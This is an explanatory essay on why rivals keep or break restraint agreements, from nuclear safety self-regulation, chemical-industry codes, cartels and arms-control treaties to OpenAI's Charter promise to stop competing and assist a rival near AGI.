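Rivals have often agreed to hold back in fields other than AI, and some agreements lasted for decades. Companies have policed each other's safety and limited their own output, and hostile states have capped their fleets and missiles. In most cases, a party that cheated could gain an advantage but not win permanently. That probably made these agreements easier to sustain than an agreement to stop a race to superintelligence would be.

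### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own safety. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, calls INPO the industry's voluntary regulatory body. It works alongside the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of Camacho's article.

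INPO sets standards together with its members and sends teams of experienced plant operators, who know where problems tend to hide, to inspect each site. It also ranks the plants from best to worst and shows the list to chief executives at a closed session of its annual conference, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes. The public does not see the ratings, so the pressure comes from other executives.

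The utilities had a strong reason to care about each other's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney argues that this shared liability prompted the industry to create INPO, and that a utility outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to insure a plant. Devanney is a harsh critic of the NRC, but INPO's *Member Services* page also presents its standards as a way for members to meet insurance requirements.

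The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked losing the use of its plant. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so an operator lost little by helping another to improve, whereas an AI developer would be helping a direct rival.

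The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

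INPO's membership may not stay complete. In April 2026 Camacho reported that several nuclear startups were balking at joining, although one newcomer, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). An agreement among AI companies would have the same difficulty with newcomers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

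Chemical companies also learned that one firm's accident could damage them all. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

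The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain kinds of action but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do so by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One member of the association's board said the approach had "no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust rules restrict the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

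King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

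Firms in the programme were dirtier than others of similar size in the same branch, and from 1990 they improved more slowly. Their relative scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of non-members, while the typical spread in annual improvement was about 0.4 points. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison of members with non-members, but not in a stricter test, which in effect checked whether firms changed their behaviour when they joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it had slowed them down.

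King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxic emissions over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

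The study's main firm-level comparison explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study did not measure accidents or transport safety, which the codes also covered. Its results still fit an explanation that *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) applies to such programmes in general. Poor performers have the most to gain from a good label (adverse selection), and once they have it, they have little reason to do the work (moral hazard). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care.

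The industry later replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King concluded from further research that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

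INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked: fewer companies, less competition between them, expert inspectors and a regulator that could act on what the inspectors found. Comparing two programmes cannot show which advantage mattered most. Still, a pledge by AI companies to follow good practice, without outside checks or penalties, would resemble Responsible Care much more than it would INPO.

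### How long cartels last

Cartels resemble an agreement to slow down more closely than safety programmes do, because their members promise to produce less than they could. Many international cartels before the Second World War also resembled treaties between states, because their members could meet openly and punish each other but no court would enforce their contracts. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a large body of research on how long cartels survive. The table gives some of the samples they compared.

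| Sample | Number of cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels that ended between 1920 and 1939 | 28 | 3.7 years |
| American export cartels, 1918–1965 | 125 | 5.3 years (median) |
| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| International cartels prosecuted in the 1990s | 42 | about 5 years |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |

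Cartels' lifespans varied widely around these averages. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a hundred years before it first broke down. The Japanese export cartels had the longest average life in the table, and their government actively supported them.

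Cheating brought down fewer cartels than the theory of repeated games might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels most often failed because new competitors entered or members disagreed over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Disputes sometimes became easier to settle as a cartel gained experience, but entry became more likely with time, because high prices gave outsiders a reason to invest. In AI, a pause by the leaders would be enough to attract newcomers, even if prices did not rise.

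Successful cartels controlled cheating mainly by monitoring their members, for example by selling through joint agencies or having members report their sales to each other. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This suggests that the threat of punishment works best when nobody has to carry it out, though it doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since a cartel in trouble has more occasion to retaliate.

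Having few members helped cartels succeed, as theory predicts. Cartels with many members also succeeded, but almost always with the help of an industry association. Where the law restricted such associations, concentrated industries had a clearer advantage. The law can also end a cartel directly. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels became more likely to break up after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement, and CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2011) also describes cartels being detected more often and ending sooner.

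These figures need some caution because researchers know most about the cartels that prosecutors caught, and some cartels survived on paper without affecting prices. The average duration also depends on the sample. The 28 interwar cartels in the table lasted 3.7 years on average, but including those still running when war broke out raises the average to 8.3 years. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, puts the average for Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 sample at eight years.

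Cartels also have an advantage that an AI pause would lack, because their members profit from restricting output as soon as prices rise. A developer that pauses gives up revenue now in return for a safer world that its competitors will share. If firms that profit from restraint typically keep it up for five to eight years, AI companies may find it hard to last as long unless they fear the danger much more than cartel members fear low prices.

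### Battleships that spies could count

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and other large warships. They set their total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, scrapped ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years, without appointing any inspectors.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why governments that agreed to limit their battleships did not need inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it was ready. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship from some source. Governments could not detect that a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but a small excess would not have changed the balance of power.

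The Washington treaty's limits held for more than a decade and saved money on large warships. Competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty restricted only in size and gun calibre, until the London treaty of 1930 limited their numbers as well. After its politics had moved towards military expansion, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and it was free of the limits two years later. The other powers could respond only by building more. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed on a limit for battleship guns that would rise if Japan refused to accept it, but this threat did not bring Japan back.

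Japan left the treaty openly, as the terms allowed, so verification had worked. The treaty gave the other members two years' warning but gave no one the power to make Japan stay. Afterwards, Japanese shipyards hid the giant battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of the ship's guns.

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Their number and their suspicion of each other were much the same in all these talks, so neither can explain why only the naval talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how visible each kind of force was. A country with conscription could quickly enlarge its army, and factories that built civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Reliable checks would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low it had let its stocks of war material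 run, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of it, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Large AI data centres are as hard to hide as battleships, but, as with an aircraft factory, it is hard to judge from outside what they are used for.

### Nuclear tests, missiles and germs

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The hardest problem was underground testing, because a small explosion could not always be distinguished from an earthquake at a distance. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three countries gave up on the full ban and later that year signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the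 atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them from afar.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But testing continued underground, as did the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having without them because the original parties had done most of the testing. A partial agreement on AI would be less useful if an outsider could build the dangerous system alone.

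Satellites later made it possible for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on limits to their missile launchers. The two countries had discussed a missile freeze in 1964, but the talks failed because neither could check the other's compliance well enough without inspectors. By 1972 their satellites were good enough to count missile silos and submarines, and that year's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for five years. Both countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to monitor. Coe and Vaynman treat the two sets of talks as a test of their theory, since similar limits became acceptable once outside monitoring improved.

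The satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside the missiles, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile. Limiting what is easiest to see can push competition towards what is harder to see, as the naval powers had also found with cruisers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside SALT I, restricted defences against missiles. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union all at once in these negotiations. A government can therefore reach an agreement with a rival while still competing with it. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that both superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance against challenges from other countries. This is a reason to expect two leading states to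 agree more easily, even if they are enemies, because an agreement can help both stay ahead of everyone else.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed in the same year as SALT I, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A plant that makes germs for weapons can be small and look much like one that makes vaccines, so satellites were of little help in detecting violations. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, yet after signing it secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it.

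Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the weapons programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The convention failed because one of its two most powerful members cheated, knowing it could do so in secret and that nobody could punish it, and not because the membership was large, although more than a hundred states eventually joined.

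The United States could comply with the Biological Weapons Convention more easily because President Nixon had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. But in 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, partly because inspections might expose its defences against biological attack and its drug companies' secrets.

### Why states refuse the inspections they need

The same fear of exposure was present in the failed talks between the world wars and in the dispute over nuclear tests. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because proving compliance can reveal a state's weaknesses.

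Their model has one state that might secretly build a weapon and another that monitors it. The monitoring state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers a breach. In each period, a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, monitoring detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *G* be the value of success to the arming state, compared with being caught and punished, and let *S* be the largest reward that the other state can offer for compliance. Leaving out discounting, the arming state keeps the agreement if

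[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, whether monitoring or the programme's own success exposes it. The right side is the expected gain from success, minus the cost. Suppose *S* is 50, *k* is 2 and *λ* is 2 per cent. Monitoring must then detect an unfinished programme at least 35 per cent of the time if *G* is 1,000, and at least 76 per cent if *G* is 2,000. Inspectors therefore need more access when a state could gain more from a secret breach.

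Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always be enough to sustain an agreement, even if a cheat could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see the breach at once and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. It would have lost nothing by signing, and both states would have saved the cost of the race in the meantime. They would not need to trust each other or want the same things.

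Real inspectors learn more than this. If access to bases and laboratories improves the monitoring state's chances in a war, that state may prefer to attack rather than keep the agreement. No agreement will therefore work if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely accept.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to ensure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was then trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as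 a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. More access could have shown that the weapons did not exist, but it could also have helped Saddam's enemies remove him.

The negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles went better. These missiles moved around on trucks, so satellites could not reliably track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators limited access to a missile factory and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had resisted inspection largely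 to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. They were still rivals, but better inspection methods had made an agreement acceptable to both.

Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different weapons and periods. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though some of that spending may have had causes other than the problem of inspection. Their evidence is strongest where the same governments accepted one limit and rejected another, as they did between the world wars, or changed their minds when monitoring improved. Other explanations are harder to rule out in the Cold War cases, because relations between the superpowers also improved before SALT I and the INF Treaty.

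Some critics of arms control think the more basic problem is whether rivals have reason to agree at all. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States and its rivals cannot reach a meaningful agreement because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks we should ask why adversaries would negotiate before asking how to enforce an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state that wants to change the world order can save money by avoiding a race. This partly answers the objection, though the saving matters little to a state that expects to win the race.

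A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to report any breach and keep everything else secret, and governments have some reason to doubt this because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

### Punishment without a court

No world court can compel a great power to keep a treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Great powers therefore punish each other for breaking an agreement by withdrawing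 from it, imposing sanctions or retaliating in some other way.

Withdrawing from an agreement to punish a violation also hurts the country that withdraws, because it frees the violator from the agreement. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty but did not withdraw until 2019, when both countries became free to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. The delay fits a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned.

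A state can sometimes get another to reverse a breach by withholding something else the violator wants. In 1983 the United States found by satellite that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range missiles until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The pressure took six years to work, and the radar did not decide the arms race in that time.

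Sanctions also need time to work and a target that depends on trade. They helped persuade Iraq to suspend its weapons programmes, but it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. The United States and China could do each other far more economic harm than Iraq could do to anyone, so sanctions between them would be a greater threat but would also cost the country imposing them more.

When the NRC closed a nuclear plant, it punished one operator while the rest continued to follow the rules, and it did not have to make any plant less safe to do so. States that sign a treaty with each other lack this advantage because they have no government above them.

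### Whether good compliance means that a treaty works

States keep most of their treaties, but scholars disagree about what this proves. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep their promises. They attributed most breaches to unclear terms, a lack of resources or the time it takes to change policy, and concluded that help and discussion achieve more than sanctions.

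George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty can bring greater benefits, but it also gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishments.

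In the stop-or-race game, where stopping together earns each state 10, a penalty of 3 was enough to deter racing when racing alone earned 12. If racing alone earns 20, the penalty must be more than 10. Suppose the parties can never impose a penalty above 3. They will then sign only agreements under which cheating gains little, and they will keep nearly all of them. The lack of stronger penalties will have prevented every more ambitious agreement, but an observer who saw only the signed ones might conclude that punishment was unnecessary.

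Several Cold War agreements required little of their parties. The test ban let both superpowers keep testing underground, SALT I let them add warheads, and the Biological Weapons Convention required the United States to give up weapons it had already renounced. The naval treaty of 1922 required more. Its parties scrapped warships and abandoned others they were building, even though the treaty had no inspectors or strong punishment. But Japan left once it wanted a larger fleet than the treaty allowed.

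Those who think that treaties change behaviour have two main answers. One is that a modest agreement can lead to a deeper one. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and three years later they agreed to phase them out. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so Downs and colleagues could claim it as an example of enforcement.

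Statistical evidence suggests that a formal commitment can influence a government even without a strong penalty. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments were more likely to leave them unrestricted. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the governments that made this promise were those already likely to keep it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them made the promise, and still found an effect. The finding is weak evidence about an AI treaty, because a government might break such a treaty in the hope of gaining a decisive military advantage, which is not a motive for breaking a promise about currency payments.

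The argument about depth also applies to early agreements on AI. If two governments promise not to do something that neither had planned to do, they will probably keep the promise, but this does not show that they would also keep a promise to stop racing.

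## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing and assist a suitable rival if that rival was about to build AGI first. The promise, often called the merge-and-assist clause, went further than most arms-control treaties and did not require any other company to agree. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory funded by donors, so it had no investors to repay if it stopped competing.

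### The terms of the promise

OpenAI explained in the clause that it feared late-stage AGI development would become a competitive race without enough time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

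OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it did not define "value-aligned". Presumably the rival must share OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity, which might rule out a careful laboratory that worked for a single government.

The trigger is a forecast of the rival's success, which makes sense because help that arrived after the rival had built AGI would come too late to slow the race. But OpenAI did not say who would estimate the odds that an unfinished and largely secret project will succeed. It also wrote only that the trigger "might" take this form, so a rival that passed the threshold could not count on OpenAI's help.

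The clause does not mention a merger. OpenAI could keep the promise by merging with the rival, or by lending it staff or computing power. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society. It therefore had a stated reason to race until the clause was triggered, and the clause would restrain it only near the end of the race.

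### What the clause would do in a race

In the full-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5, a rival leads OpenAI by 0.1, and OpenAI leads the next company by 0.2. The limit on the rival's safety is 0.2. If OpenAI stops competing, the rival's nearest competitor is 0.3 behind and the limit rises to 0.6. If OpenAI's staff and computers add another 0.1 to the rival's lead, the limit rises to 0.8. The same promise from the company in last place would achieve much less, because the leader's lead over its nearest competitor would stay the same when that company stopped.

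The clause could also reduce enmity long before anyone came close to AGI. A company that intends to help a careful rival regards that rival's victory as nearly as good as its own, so it has little reason to cut safety to get ahead. If two companies each lowered their enmity from 1 to 0.5, their safety level would rise from 0.5 to 1 in the version of the model where *μ* is 1 and neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. But the rival would have to lower its enmity too.

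A rival that wants OpenAI's help has a reason to be careful, since only a safety-conscious project qualifies. It also has a reason to get close to AGI quickly. OpenAI can avoid having to stop by staying ahead, so leaders who didn't want to stop might race harder.

The clause is harder to apply when two rivals qualify. If they are only 0.1 apart when OpenAI withdraws, the leader's safety still cannot exceed 0.2. OpenAI could make the race safer by helping the leader pull away, whereas helping both equally would not change the gap. But the follower might be more careful, and OpenAI would then have to choose between helping the safer company and widening the lead. It could also offer its help only if the two rivals combined.

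The clause would also be hard to carry out if the rival were in another country. OpenAI did not limit it to American projects, but a US government that feared losing ground to China would be unlikely to let OpenAI share its methods with a Chinese developer. OpenAI could still stop competing without assisting the rival, but other American companies would then carry on, perhaps with more government support than before. The clause is therefore most useful in a race among companies under one government.

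### Who decides, and who could object

OpenAI decides whether the rival qualifies, based on the rival's values and chance of success, even though OpenAI would lose a great deal by deciding that it does. No competitor can force it to make that judgement, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence OpenAI would need.

OpenAI did once agree to let outsiders judge a similar question, whether it had achieved AGI. For years, its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how this arrangement changed. The companies reportedly agreed at one point to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about 100 billion dollars in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 they announced that an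 independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They appear to have dropped the whole arrangement in April 2026. Microsoft had money at stake and could insist on a test that didn't rely on OpenAI's word. The rivals that might benefit from the merge-and-assist clause have no contract with OpenAI, so they lack that bargaining power.

OpenAI's leaders would need other people's cooperation to keep the promise, even if they wanted to keep it. Investors who paid for a chance to own part of the winner would lose most of what they paid for unless they received a share of the rival. Employees also own shares, and they can leave for a competitor that is still racing. Antitrust law could block a merger of two leading developers, and it can forbid an agreement not to compete even without a merger.

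### The talks with Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival after its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. News outlets soon reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, later described the talks under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said the talks quickly collapsed because of "practical obstacles", which the institute thinks were probably the companies' agreements with their investors. He also testified that other directors supported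 the idea much more than he did, and that Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account, so it remains unclear who started the talks.

The episode was only an indirect test of the clause, because the board was looking for a way out of a crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI. It tested whether OpenAI's board could carry out a merger that its staff and investors had not chosen. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he did. A board that invoked the clause would have a better reason to give its staff, but they could still leave.

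### The Charter in the 2025 restructuring

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* explains that the company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. A director who wanted to honour the stop-and-assist clause at investors' expense could therefore cite the operating agreement.

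In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The proposal did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions before they allowed a revised plan in October 2025. An attorney in the Delaware office named the Charter as one of the most important concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups signed.

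The concession is weaker than it first appears. In its agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), OpenAI promised that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but adds that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear. OpenAI clearly has to publish the Charter, but it may not have to follow it. The agreement also lists changes that need the nonprofit's written approval, such as a new mission or a merger, but rewriting the Charter is not among them.

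California's attorney general comes closest to being an outside enforcer of the clause. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the attorney general's agreement with OpenAI, and neither side can end it alone. The attorney general would have a strong case if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that a particular rival was value-aligned and more likely than not to build AGI within two years.

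The nonprofit has more direct influence. It appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. If stopping for a rival counted as such a decision, the directors would have to disregard shareholders' losses, but OpenAI has not publicly said how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Its chair has testified that the committee formally requested delays twice, though delaying a product is a much smaller step than handing staff and computers to a competitor.

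Stopping would also cost the nonprofit money. It received 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth about 130 billion dollars, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this bonus could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Most of the nonprofit's directors are also not independent of the company. By autumn 2026, nine of the eleven also sat on the company's board, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*.

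### Whether a rival has already met the trigger

In early 2026 some critics argued that the trigger had already been met and that OpenAI should stop. Their case depends on how near AGI is and how close OpenAI's rivals are to it. Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were almost level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026. If OpenAI expected to succeed within months, it should have given rivals at nearly the same level at least an even chance of succeeding within two years.

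The argument leaves out a condition in the clause, which applies only if a rival comes close to building AGI *before* OpenAI does. A company that expects to finish by December can claim that no rival will. OpenAI could also deny that a given rival is safety-conscious. Both replies are convenient for OpenAI, but they are consistent with what it wrote.

They also expose a flaw in the promise's design. A race is most dangerous when the leaders are nearly tied, but it is then hardest to show that a rival will finish first. OpenAI's duty to stop would be clearest when a rival was far ahead, and that rival would already have time to be careful.

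### New principles, and a Charter still on the website

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, lists five principles for OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The merge-and-assist clause is not among them. In the nearest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This allows for a joint pause, which the 2018 clause did not mention, but it includes no trigger and no promise to let anyone else build AGI first.

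A press comparison reposted by index.vn called the new position on competition a 180-degree shift. It also counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new principles. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but did not explain why he left the clause out. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again described its work as guided by the five new principles.

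OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, however. Not For Private Gain confirmed that it was still on the company's website in September 2026 with the clause in place, and Willison had found its text unchanged since at least March 2019. The Charter therefore remains in force as a published policy, which OpenAI has agreed with California to keep public. It is unclear whether OpenAI would act on the clause, because the company has given little sign of how it now regards the commitment. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to address this in its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, and to describe any preparations it had made to carry out the promise.

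### Two earlier ideas for changing the payoffs

Researchers proposed other ways to make companies less eager to race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI in 2019, argued that companies underinvest in safety because they face a collective action problem, in which each would invest more if it knew that the others would too. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in the stop-or-race game.

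| Factor | Change in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | The probability *p* that the rival stops rises |
| Shared upside | Stopping together is worth more than 10 |
| Low exposure | Stopping alone is worth more than 0 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less than *x* |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worth less than 1 |

Low exposure matters most for the merge-and-assist clause, because OpenAI would stop while its rival carried on. Let *S* be the value of stopping alone. If *S* is below 1 and *x* is below 10, a company should stop when *p* is greater than (1 − *S*)/(11 − *S* − *x*). When *x* is 9, raising *S* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the required chance from one in two to one in three. If *S* is above 1, the company should stop whatever the rival does. A guaranteed share in the rival's project could raise *S* above 1, so whether OpenAI has any reason to keep the promise may depend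 on the terms it left to later agreements.

Askell and colleagues recommended more modest measures. They wanted companies to correct mistaken beliefs about each other, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward those that met safety standards. These measures would mostly build trust and would do less to reduce the advantage of winning, which grows as AI becomes more powerful.

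The Windfall Clause addresses that advantage. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed it in 2020 as a binding promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, measured as a share of world economic output. Suppose a company pledges half of its profits above 1 per cent of world output, which is somewhat more than a trillion dollars a year. If it earned a trillion dollars above that level, it would give away 500 billion, but at today's profits it would give nothing. Companies should be more willing to sign before anyone knows who will win, because each is then giving up only money it is unlikely to earn.

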